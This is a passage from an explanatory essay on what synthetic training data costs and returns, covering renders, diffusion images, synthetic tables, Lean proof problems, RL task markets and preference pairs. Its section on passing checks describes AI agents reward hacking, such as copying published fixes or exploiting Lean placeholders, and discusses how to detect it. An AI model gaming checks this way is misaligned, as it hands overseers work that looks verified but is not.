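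Bay and colleagues found a clearer benefit with even fewer photographs. They had 160 training photographs of warehouse pallets and three sets of 500 renders. The first set imitated the warehouse, the second mixed realistic and random elements, and the third was almost entirely random and occasionally included a wheelchair or television. They repeated every experiment with ten random starting points. They used a stricter measure than mAP@50 because it averages the score over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

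Trained on 16 photographs alone, the detector scored 64.3 on ordinary pallets and 46.6 on pallets with unusual colours or positions. Adding any of the three sets of renders improved both results. The half-realistic set helped most on ordinary pallets, and the random set helped most on unusual ones. Training on the renders first and the photographs second usually worked better than mixing them. Renders alone did at best somewhat better than the 16 photographs on ordinary pallets, and they did clearly worse than the larger sets of photographs.

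These effects are small, the test sets had only 20 photographs of each kind, and some of the differences are within the variation between runs. For a project of this size, testing whether the renders help can cost more than making them. Rendering 500 images took about two hours on one consumer graphics card, while each training run took about 19 hours on a far more expensive data-centre processor.

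### Images from diffusion models

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, usually guided by a text prompt. It needs no 3D assets, but a person or another model has to add any boxes or outlines, and the picture may not match the prompt.

Early results were mixed. In 2024, Fan, Chen and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, trained classifiers on up to 64 million pictures from three generators of the time. Up to about 4 million pictures, the loss on real photographs followed a power law,

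L ∝ D^(−k),

where D is the number of training images. The exponent k was smaller for generated images than for real ones, so each doubling of the generated set helped less. The main reason was that the generators couldn't draw some of the classes correctly, such as vine snakes. Generated images did relatively better when the test consisted of sketches or artworks instead of ordinary photographs, and there they could even beat the real training set.

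Fan and colleagues also trained models to match images with captions, and measured their average accuracy on 15 recognition tasks. With 1 million captions, real images gave 9.9%, generated ones 7.9%, and both together 16.5%. With 371 million captions, the corresponding figures were 65.7%, 48.8% and 66.1%. Adding generated images to real ones therefore raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points when real images were scarce, but by only 0.4 points at the largest scale.

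Diffusion models can also edit real photographs. In *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection*, Félix, Dehban and Ventura (2026) had a model redraw one object at a time inside a mask and kept the original boxes as labels. This avoids labelling, but a redrawn object, such as a fish, may be smaller than its original box. They started with 200 real images from each of six datasets, added 50, 100 or 200 edited ones, and trained each detector three times. For each dataset, they chose the number of edited images that performed best on validation images and measured the result on separate test images.

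The edited images helped on four datasets and hurt on two. Scores rose most on brain scans, from 21.4 to 31.6 on the strict measure used for the pallets, and fell most on road traffic, from 44.8 to 42.0. All four gains came on datasets where a detector trained on only the 200 real images scored below 22, and both losses came where it scored above 35. This suggests that edited images are most useful when the detector is still poor, but there were only six datasets, and some results varied enormously between runs. The experiments also didn't test what effect 50 to 200 more real images would have had.

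Using more edited images didn't reliably produce a larger gain. On validation scans, 50 edited images improved the score by 17.9 points, 100 by 7.8 and 200 by 14.7. Editing randomly chosen objects gave a larger average gain than directing the edits towards sizes and positions missing from the real set, although the directed edits helped slightly more often.

The researchers also filtered the edited images with a program. It checked that each edit had stayed inside its mask, left no obvious seam and changed at least 15% of the masked pixels, and then favoured varied examples. Filtering improved the detector in 7 of 18 comparisons and made it worse in the other 11. Passing a check for visible defects evidently does not guarantee that an image is useful for training, so a buyer who pays for filtering should test the detector with and without it.

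### Why realistic images can be poor training data

People judge realism one picture at a time, which can miss problems in the whole set that a detector learns from. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured the realism of individual images and the range of the set separately, as density and coverage. Both measures use a neighbourhood around each real image, made up of the images that are similar to it according to a vision model. Density measures how many generated images fall into these neighbourhoods, and coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood. If a generator produced a thousand convincing pictures of torn cartons that all resembled the same five out of a hundred real photographs, density would be high but coverage would be only 5%.

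Many of the generators that made poor training data had this pattern when the prompt was just the object's name. The individual pictures were still good examples of their class, since a classifier trained on real photographs recognised them easily.

Fine detail is another reason. Many image generators work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end. Adamkiewicz and colleagues isolated the effect of this process by compressing and expanding real photographs with the components used by three generators, then training classifiers on the results. A person would probably not notice the difference in the pictures, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 73.0% to about 70%. For classifiers that saw only the fine detail, it fell from 51.6% to about 37%.

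The problem also affects detectors. A detector trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, scored 11.9 on the strict measure, compared with 20.2 for one trained on real images. Training on pictures from Qwen-Image, released in 2025, produced a score of 3.1. A segmentation model labelled both the real and the generated pictures, so worse labelling of the generated ones could explain part of the gap. The generated pictures all came from prompts containing only a class name, so a buyer should at least try varied and detailed prompts before giving up on a newer generator.

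Making renders look more realistic can backfire in a similar way. The GAN in the landmine study reduced the measured difference in brightness, colour and edges between renders and real images from 31.95 to 5.74. Yet replacing half of the real images with these restyled renders lowered the detector's score by 17.3 to 19.9 points, roughly ten times the drop with plain renders. Li and colleagues had trained the GAN on an earlier set of renders, and it left a greenish tint around the mines. A detector could learn to rely on that tint, which real mines don't have.

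Some kinds of realism don't affect performance, such as a realistic background when the detector has to ignore the background anyway. When Araya-Martinez and colleagues replaced random backgrounds with a 3D scan of the actual test environment, the score went from 92.5 to 92.1.

An engineer should therefore randomise the features the detector must ignore and accurately reproduce the features it needs. For the parcel detector, the logos, tape and belt colour can vary widely. The torn edge of a carton must look realistic, because random materials would remove what distinguishes a tear from a printed pattern.

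### What separates the successes from the failures

Renders worked best for objects whose geometry is known exactly. M5 screws all have the same shape, and the factory-parts study had accurate models of the parts in its test photographs. The fruit study used 3D models from a public website that may not have matched the fruit on the table, and real fruit varies from piece to piece. Training on renders alone scored 95.1 in the factory-parts study and 65.6 in the fruit study, a large gap, though the studies also differ in other ways. The depot is in between because it knows the shape of an intact carton but can only approximate how cartons get crushed.

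Rendering useful training images is easier when the scene is controlled. Araya-Martinez and colleagues improved their score by limiting the virtual camera to distances like those in their test, and improved it further by copying the real camera's lens properties. A camera fixed above a belt allows the same. The landmine detectors had to work at different heights, in different seasons and at different times of day. The average score of detectors trained only on renders fell from 51.8 at 5 metres to 10.5 at 20 metres, while that of detectors trained on real images fell from 85.7 to 59.7.

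Exact labels are worth more when people can't draw them accurately. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Microsoft, 2021) used 100,000 rendered faces to train models that locate facial features and outline parts of the face. These models were about as accurate as models trained on real photographs, and the renders could supply hundreds of precisely placed points per face, far more than an annotator could mark consistently. The paper still needed some real labels to adjust for the conventions of human annotators, who didn't place points exactly where the renderer did. A renderer saves much less work on a box around a pallet or a banana, which a person can draw in seconds.

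Adding some real images made every successful use of renders better or more dependable. The detector can learn from them what the renderer gets wrong, and a factory can usually take a few in an afternoon. Real images are also needed for testing, because scores on synthetic validation images don't reliably predict performance on real photographs. Detectors trained on the two best sets of factory-part renders both scored 99.3 on their own synthetic validation images, but one scored 95.1 on real photographs and the other 92.5.

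Real images can also make the renders unnecessary. Before paying $5,000 for a pipeline, the depot should label 50 photographs of damaged parcels and train a detector on those alone. If that detector does as well as the fruit detector did on a familiar background, adding renders could hardly improve it.

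## Data from formulas, simulators and automatic checking

A render of a crushed carton depends on somebody's guess about how cartons crush, but some tasks have known rules. Suppose the depot also wants a model to plan how to load its vans. A program can generate any number of parcel lists and use simple arithmetic to check whether a proposed load stays within the weight limit and fits without overlaps. Checking a load is much easier than finding a good one, so the model can make thousands of attempts and train on those that pass.

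The case for synthetic data is strongest when a rule supplies the label or an automatic checker verifies the answer. Nobody has to pay for labelling, so the main costs are inventing useful problems and running the computers.

### Training on invented tables

TabPFN makes predictions from tables. The depot might have a table with a row for each parcel, columns for its weight, carton type and carrier, and a last column recording whether it arrived damaged. The task is to predict the last column for new parcels. The usual method has been to train a new set of decision trees on each table, using a program such as CatBoost. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, instead trained TabPFN, a single neural network, on about 100 million synthetic tables and then applied it to real ones.

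A program makes each synthetic table as follows:

1. It picks the number of rows, the number of columns and the difficulty at random.
2. It draws a random causal graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow from one point to another means that the first quantity influences the second.
3. It gives the arrows random functions. Some are small neural networks with random weights, some are decision trees, and some turn numbers into categories.
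4. For each row, it feeds random numbers into the points that have no incoming arrows, then computes the other points by following the arrows, adding a little noise at each step.
5. It picks some points at random to be the columns and another to be the label.
6. It distorts or rounds some columns and deletes some values, because real tables have skewed numbers and gaps.

The value at point i is therefore

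zᵢ = fᵢ(z_parents(i), εᵢ),

where the parents are the points with arrows into i, fᵢ is the random function and εᵢ is the noise.

During training, the program hides the labels of some rows, and the network predicts them from the rest of the table. After millions of tables, the network has learned a general method for filling in a column. The depot then supplies its labelled parcels and its new ones together, and the network predicts the missing labels in one pass, without any change to its weights.

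The synthetic tables have to cover a wide enough range of relationships to include the kinds that occur in real tables, but none of them has to look like the depot's. The network approximates Bayesian prediction. The generator's settings determine how likely each kind of relationship is initially, and the depot's rows, which are the network's only source of information about parcels, then favour some kinds over others.

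Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They rescaled the scores on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. On classification tasks, TabPFN averaged 0.939 with default settings and 0.952 after tuning, while CatBoost averaged 0.752 and 0.822. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and beat the conventional methods even after four hours of tuning them.

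TabPFN also matched CatBoost's default accuracy with half as many training rows, so using it instead of CatBoost roughly doubled the effective sample size of a real table. Some of that benefit may come from the network's design. Training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards, or about 2,700 card-hours. At a hypothetical rate of 50 cents an hour, this would cost about $1,300, and the same network can be reused for every table. The research needed to design the generator probably cost far more.

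### The latest TabPFN and its limits

A generator can leave out structures that are common in real tables. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models, including TabPFN 2.6, on 142 real datasets. On datasets with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN and similar general-purpose models were competitive or better. Conventional models did better on larger datasets and on grouped ones, where the test rows come from a group that is missing from the training rows. Predicting damage at a newly opened depot from the records of older depots would be a grouped task. Some of the researchers work for Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, so they had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

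Prior Labs released TabPFN-3.5 in September 2026, and it was still the newest model in the company's *Changelog* (2026) in November. According to the company's own report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the model handles up to a million rows and 6,000 columns. The developers changed the generator to make more tables with many columns, with grouped rows, and with categories that have many possible values. They also enlarged the network, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the new tables.

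The strongest variant ranked first on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, and won 96% of its comparisons with the best conventional method. Tuned conventional neural networks still did best on grouped, time-ordered and very large datasets. When the company left out datasets with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these networks on grouped and time-ordered data. The licence for the downloadable version forbids commercial use, so the depot would have to pay to use the model.

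Amazon has also made its synthetic tables more varied. *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) reports that the wider mix helped Amazon's model take the lead among single models on TabArena in November.

Tests by other researchers support the general approach but don't show that it is always best. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets. General-purpose table models were the strongest family, but decision trees and tuned neural networks were often the better choice when time or computing was limited. *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) found that TabFM, a Google model trained on synthetic tables, predicted changes in firms' earnings more accurately than every alternative tested. Training on invented tables also keeps tests on past years from being too easy, because the model can't have memorised firms' later results, whereas a language model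 may have read about them.

### Forecasting from short histories

The same idea works for forecasting, at least when real data is scarce. Nixtla, a software vendor that offers tools for forecasting and generating synthetic series, trained a small neural network on synthetic monthly series and used it to forecast the last 18 months of real series from M3, a standard collection. When each real series had only 48 months of history, the network's error was about 20% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on the real data, and it was lower in all ten repetitions. With more than about 100 months of history, the network trained from scratch was better.

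In a separate test, Nixtla added synthetic series to small sets of 3 to 30 real ones from another collection and trained a different type of model on the mixture. The synthetic series gave no reliable gain over 20 repetitions. An earlier version of the test had shown a large gain, but it disappeared once Nixtla rescaled each series properly and ran more repetitions. The synthetic series had been making up for a badly prepared baseline, so the baseline's preparation is worth checking whenever a seller reports a big improvement.

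A depot that opened four years ago could therefore try forecasting its monthly parcel numbers with a network trained on synthetic series, though a depot with ten years of records should probably train one on those records.

### Mathematics with a proof checker

In the tables, the rule supplies the label, but in mathematics a model can search for the answer itself and have a program check it. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can verify every step of a proof. But people have written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind dealt with this shortage when it trained its AlphaProof system.

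To generate problems, a language model first translated about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each. The translator started from about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand, and in a final test it correctly translated 60% of 50 Olympiad-style problems. Its mistakes did little harm to the training data because a mistranslated problem is usually a different problem, and Lean can still check a proof of it.

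AlphaProof then attempted the problems. A scheduling program gave it a statement and a limit on computing, and chose at random whether it should prove or disprove the statement. The scheduler favoured new statements and those AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it raised the limit after failures. A neural network suggested the next steps and estimated how much of the proof remained, while a search program tried different sequences of steps.

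Lean checked the results, and AlphaProof trained only on the steps of successful proofs and disproofs. The improved network then tried the remaining problems, and the cycle repeated. A tenth of the training examples in this stage came from proofs written by people. Before this stage, the network had learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, so the system still depended on a great deal of real data.

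The labels needed no human work. Making the problem statements took about 100,000 days of computing on one of Google's AI chips, or 1.8 minutes per statement. Training on them took less, about 80,000 days, or 1.4 minutes per statement.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems that did not involve geometry. Experts translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took two to three days on each one it solved. It later solved 56.1% of a set of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates when run with the most computation.

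General-purpose models have since overtaken it. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a simple program for working with Lean, and the model solved 670 of 672 Putnam problems. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists several systems reported to have solved all 672. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model with downloadable weights, solved 598 in the *h1* tests at about $1.08 per problem. For anyone who needs formal proofs, such a model is worth trying before paying to train a specialised one.

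Checking can itself become a large expense. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Pythagoras-Prover* that running Lean on every example limited how much training data they could make. They built about 800,000 checked examples, then created variants with new proofs and quickly tested only whether each proof addressed the right statement. When they ran Lean on a random sample of 2,000 variants, 87.8% passed. Using the quick test instead of Lean saved most of s, the checking cost in the earlier formula for the cost of a usable example, (m + s)/p, but meant accepting that about one proof in eight was wrong.

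A system can also invent its own problems as it improves. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), one model writes an easier version of each problem that another has failed to solve, and Lean checks the new attempts. Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem is worth learning from. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, note that such problem writers tend to drift towards needlessly complicated theorems, and propose measuring the variety of the theorems and steering the problem writer to increase it.

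### Tasks in simulated software

Developers use the same method to train agents, models that carry out jobs by operating software. The agent works in an environment such as a code repository or a copy of a travel website. Each task has an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates, and a checker that compares the agent's answer with the correct one. The agent makes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat what worked.

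Specialist companies build these environments and tasks for AI developers. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI. The price for a website copy comes from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026).

| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
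| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

An environment is a fixed cost, and one copy of an application may support hundreds of tasks. In an invented example, if a developer buys a copy of a website for $20,000 and 200 tasks at $500 each, the total cost per task is $600. If the environment is instead a $300,000 copy of a product, the total cost per task is $2,000.

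Training compares successful attempts at a task with failed ones, so a task is usable only if the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing a success if the success rate is 2%, but only a 6% chance if the rate is 0.1%. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. The buyer therefore has to keep replacing tasks with harder ones as the model improves.

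Automatic generation can make coding tasks much cheaper to produce. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to public software projects. A language model worked out how to install each project, and a program ran the project's tests before and after the change. SWE-rebench kept a task only if at least one test failed beforehand, the change fixed every failing test, and no other test broke. This left 21,336 tasks, or 4.7% of the original changes. If processing each change cost 10 cents (an invented figure), each usable task would cost about $2.11.

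The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub to train its V3.2 model. These tasks combine real code with automatic checking. The SWE-smith project makes more tasks by inserting bugs into working code and keeping the bugs that cause a test to fail.

### Do cheap tasks waste computing?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that saving money on RL tasks is a false economy. They wrote the article for their company, Mechanize, which sells such tasks and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

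Erdil and colleagues estimate the computing cost of a task by multiplying the number of tokens per attempt by the price per token and the number of attempts. With 500,000 tokens per attempt, $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts, a task uses $480 of computing in one training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses it in five runs. They treat data and computing as complementary inputs, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. On that view, paying only $100 for a task would waste much of the $2,400. In August 2025 they predicted that within about a year leading developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task, and that they would move away from automatically generated tasks.

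The result depends heavily on the inputs. Attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens at the time, and the figure of 500,000 assumed another year of rapid growth. The $15 was the public price of xAI's Grok 4 model. That price is right only if the developer could have sold the same computing to customers. Otherwise, the right figure is the cost of running the chips, which is probably lower. The table uses an invented $5 for that cost.

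| Assumptions | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $480 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt | $96 | $480 |
| $5 per million tokens | $160 | $800 |
| Both changes | $32 | $160 |

A developer can also drop bad tasks early by running eight trial attempts, which would cost $60 under the original assumptions and expose many tasks that are broken or too easy. But a good task with a 2% success rate would produce no successes in eight attempts 85% of the time, so this screening would also discard many of the hardest tasks.

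Even if computing does cost $2,400 per task, the best price for the task depends on how much more a model learns from an expensive one. Suppose a task costs d to buy and C to train on, and the model learns an amount q(d) from it. A fixed budget pays for a number of tasks proportional to 1/(d + C), so the developer should choose d to maximise

q(d) / (d + C).

If q(d) is proportional to d^θ, the best price is

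d = C·θ / (1 − θ).

This supports the claim that spending per task should rise in proportion to computing. The right amount, however, depends on θ.

| Extra learning from doubling the task's price | θ | Best price when C = $2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 0.5 | $2,400 |
| 15% | 0.2 | $600 |
| 3% | 0.04 | $100 |

Erdil and colleagues give no measurement of this effect. If doubling the price adds only 3%, $100 is the best price to pay. The formula also assumes that each new task teaches something separate. In the experiments by He and colleagues described earlier, doubling the number of environments helped more than doubling the number of tasks, so some of the money may be better spent on a wider variety of environments.

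AlphaProof is evidence that making problems and learning from them are complementary, since Google DeepMind used similar amounts of computing for each. It is also evidence against the need for expensive tasks, because each problem was extremely cheap and training still worked. However, Lean's checks are exact, and the problems came from a million varied originals. Office work has no equivalent of Lean, so somebody has to design a reliable checker for each kind of task, and the case for expensive tasks is stronger there. In early 2026, a few months into the forecast period, the usual price of a task was still $200 to $2,000.

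### Passing the check without doing the job

The depot's van-loading checker tests only size, overlap and total weight, so it would accept a load with a car engine on top of a box of wine glasses. A model trained on millions of accepted loads could learn to pack this way, and more synthetic data would only reinforce the mistake. The depot could add a rule about how much weight each carton can bear, but it would first have to measure some real cartons. Simulators for driving and robotics have the same problem on a larger scale.

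Simulated software can also differ from the original. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many website copies are too buggy to be useful. An agent trained on such a copy may learn to work around faults that the real site doesn't have. Software tests can also accept a clumsy repair that a good programmer would reject.

An agent may also find a way to satisfy the checker without solving the task, which is called reward hacking. In a coding task, it might search for a published solution or look up a later version of the project that already contains the fix. Suppose 2% of attempts solve the task and 1% exploit a loophole (invented figures). Then a third of the attempts that training reinforces are cheats, and that share can grow if the loophole is easier to learn than the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a key measure of quality,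 and one seller said that achieving it takes many rounds of revision.

Proof checkers also need safeguards. Lean lets users mark an unfinished step with a placeholder or add new assumptions, so Moalla and colleagues used a second program to reject proofs that did either. That program can't detect a mistake in the original statement. For example, a public collection of Lean problems included the Poincaré conjecture, a famous theorem in topology, but left out a condition. The team's system produced a short, valid disproof of that faulty version, not of the actual theorem.

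A buyer can look for such problems by having people read a random sample of answers the checker accepted. If a sample of 100 contains no cheating, the true rate is below 3%, with 95% confidence. At ten minutes per answer and $60 an hour, reading the sample costs $1,000. By Mechanize's estimate, the computing for two tasks in a single training run costs about the same.

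## Text written by language models

The parcel depot might also want a model to answer customers whose parcels arrived broken. A program can check that a reply quotes the right order number, but it can't judge whether the reply is helpful or tactful, so people or another model must compare replies. Developers usually collect these comparisons as preference pairs, each with a prompt, two replies and a label for the better one.

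### What a preference pair costs

*Human or Synthetic?* compares human and synthetic pairs for two tasks: holding a helpful conversation and summarising a Reddit post. The researchers made each synthetic pair in four steps:

1. A program picked a persona, a short description of an imaginary person, from a public collection.
2. A small language model with 8 billion parameters wrote a conversation or a post in that persona's voice.
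3. The same model wrote two candidate replies or summaries.
4. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared the two candidates 32 times in random order, and the majority vote decided the label.

Filters removed about half of the generated text, mainly for unusual length or overused phrases. A usable pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. Judging accounted for nearly all of this cost, including $1,052.67 of the $1,068.23 spent on the helpfulness set. A single vote matched the 32-vote majority 91.9% of the time on that task, so using one vote would have cut the price to about $0.0005 a pair and changed roughly 8% of the labels.

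The human pairs came from existing collections, so the researchers had to estimate the cost of commissioning them. They based their estimate of $1.30 per pair on a 2022 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. That project cost at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 conversations. By this estimate, a human pair costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one for helpfulness and 67 times as much for summarisation.

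### What a fixed budget buys

The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each first learned to reproduce the better replies, then trained on both replies in each pair with the loss

loss = −log σ(β·(g_better − g_worse)).

Here g is the logarithm of the model's current probability of writing that reply divided by its probability when this stage began. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

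Another model, gpt-oss-20b, scored the results by comparing each trained model's answers to 2,048 prompts with reference answers from a human-labelled test set. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won.

A budget of $100 buys 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness pairs. With synthetic data, most of the improvement in helpfulness came within the first few hundred dollars, and further spending made little difference or did harm. For Olmo-3-7B, raising the budget to $1,000 lowered the win rate from 87.6% to 79.4% and raised the share of replies that stopped mid-sentence from 5.5% to 17.5%.

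The best human helpfulness data barely improved the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, which pays for 10,000 pairs, it overtook the best synthetic result on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B but not on Olmo-3-7B.

On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama-3.1-8B had a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data and a peak of 72% with synthetic data. Qwen-2.5-7B summarised fairly well before training, and small amounts of human data made it worse.

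| Human summary pairs | Cost | Win rate of Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

The researchers also split $13,000 between the two sources, spending 95% to 99% on human pairs, and the mixture nearly always did worse than the better source alone. For Llama-3.1-8B on summarisation, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%, below either source alone. Just 5% of the budget buys about 63,700 synthetic helpfulness pairs, while the other 95% buys 9,500 human ones. As with the depot's unweighted renders, the cheaper source can dominate a mixture, and the researchers didn't test giving it less weight or training on it first.

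### Would the result hold for expert data?

The win rates come from a language model's judgments. Two of the researchers also judged 50 comparisons per task and agreed with each other on 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summarisation. The model agreed with them on 66% to 78%, about as often as they agreed with each other. With 50 comparisons per task, each of these figures has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The judging model may also favour the same kinds of text as the model that labelled the synthetic pairs, which would bias the win rates towards synthetic data.

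The early plateau may be specific to this pipeline. One small model wrote all the synthetic text, so later examples probably repeated much of what was in earlier ones. With a stronger generator, or several different ones, performance might level off at a higher point. The trained models were also small, and the researchers adjusted only a limited set of added weights.

Human data varied a lot in quality. One dataset inferred preferences from Reddit scores, but jokes and early visibility also raise those scores. Training on this dataset made all three models worse. A buyer should therefore find out how people made the comparisons before paying extra for human labels.

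The researchers varied the human price only from $1.00 to $1.60 per pair, and current wages can push it far higher. At the median advertised rate of $50 an hour, $1.30 pays for about a minute and a half of one person's time. If a pair costs $45, like the X-ray labelled by two doctors, 10,000 pairs cost $450,000. Even if a better generator and judge raised the synthetic price a hundredfold, to about $1 per pair, synthetic pairs would still be much cheaper than those $45 pairs.

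The cost advantage therefore carries over to expert work, but there is no evidence that the quality does. An 8-billion-parameter model that writes passable small talk may write two wrong answers to a medical question, and a judge without medical knowledge will pick the more fluent one. As with other machine labels, experts should check a sample first.

### When a little human data helps a lot

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, viewed human data more favourably. They studied two tasks, deciding whether a real text supports a claim and answering questions about a real text. They had GPT-3.5 write claims, questions and answers for eight datasets, then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of human and synthetic data.

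In one study, researchers kept the number of training examples fixed and gradually replaced human examples with synthetic ones. On almost all the datasets, performance fell only slightly until 90% of the examples were synthetic, then dropped considerably. In a set of 5,000 synthetic examples, replacing just 125 with human ones reliably improved performance.

Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples it would take to match 200 human ones. They fitted accuracy after training on x synthetic examples to the curve

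y = a₀ + a₁·log x,

measured the accuracy y* after adding 200 human examples to a synthetic set, and solved for the size of the purely synthetic set that would do as well:

x* = exp((y* − a₀)/a₁).

Subtracting the original set gives the number of extra synthetic examples needed. The table shows the medians and their cost, assuming the same price as the helpfulness pairs, 1.02 cents each. At $1.30 each, 200 human examples would cost $260.

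| Dataset | Extra synthetic examples to match 200 human ones | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 237 | $2 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | $61 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | $172 |
| FairyTaleQA | 36,901 | $376 |

At these prices, human examples are the better purchase only on FairyTaleQA, a set of questions about children's stories. Synthetic examples would probably cost less than this in practice, because they don't need 32 votes each. The estimates of x* are also imprecise. If doubling the synthetic set adds half a percentage point, an error of one point in y* changes x* by a factor of four. For FairyTaleQA, the middle half of the estimates ranged from about 15,000 to 813,000.

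The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Ashok and May compare equal numbers of examples, while *Human or Synthetic?* compares equal spending, and a human example can improve a model more than a synthetic one without being worth 130 times the price. The studies also tested very different mixtures. Human pairs made up about 13% to 44% of the helpfulness mixtures in *Human or Synthetic?*, but only 2.5% of the 5,000-example mixture that worked so well for Ashok and May. *Human or Synthetic?* did not test adding 125 human pairs, which would cost about $160, to a synthetic set.

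The tasks also differ, since questions about a text have right answers. A few human examples can show a model how the dataset's writers phrase and label things. This may explain part of the gain, but probably not all of it, because accuracy also fell with more synthetic data when Ashok and May tested on a dataset they hadn't used for training.

The depot could start with a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic pairs for its customer replies. It could then have staff compare 125 pairs of replies, and train with and without those comparisons.

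### Rephrasing web text

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. The text needs no labels, but developers are running short of good text. One remedy is to have a model rewrite existing web pages, keeping the information but changing the wording.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with web pages rephrased as clear prose or questions and answers, and with textbook chapters a model wrote from scratch. They measured the models' loss on separate collections of text.

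Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, but a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster at large data budgets. For example, a model that needed 100 billion tokens of web text could reach the same loss with 10 to 20 billion tokens of the mixture, of which about 3 to 7 billion would be rephrased. The best share of rephrased text was about 30% in most of the larger runs. Textbook chapters alone gave clearly worse results than web text, and a mixture with two-thirds textbook chapters was also worse.

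The web text in these experiments was unfiltered, so some of the speed-up may have come from cleaning up bad pages. A developer that already filters its text could gain less.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) turned filtered web pages into maths problems, tables, tutorials or lists of frequently asked questions. For all four formats, models trained on half synthetic and half web text scored higher on a set of benchmarks than models trained on synthetic text alone. The gap was largest for tutorials (14.3 against 12.3) and too small to matter for maths problems (15.3 against 15.2).

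Here the best synthetic share was 60% to 80%, about twice what Kang and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the benchmarks consist largely of questions, which the new formats resemble, whereas Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted ordinary text. The synthetic formats also made models worse at some common-sense tests, so the right share depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

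Using a large model to generate training text is often a waste of money. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit above about 1 billion parameters for most prompts. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter generator beat one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better than the 8-billion one. Varied output mattered more than correctly formatted, complete output. One generator followed the format in every maths problem checked but began 115 out of 1,000 with identical text. Models learned more from the output of another generator, even though it produced complete solutions only 68% of the time.

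Niklaus and colleagues used that second generator to make 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours on H100 graphics processors. At an assumed $2 an hour, this would cost $29,400, or 6 cents per million tokens. An earlier project with a 70-billion-parameter generator took about 352,000 hours to make 400 billion tokens, which would cost $1.76 per million at the same rate.

Developers use rephrased text on a large scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens made for pre-training, about 6.5 trillion of them based on web text. DatologyAI, the data company that made the tokens, had warned in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that good synthetic text is hard to make and can be extremely expensive.

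### Getting more out of scarce text

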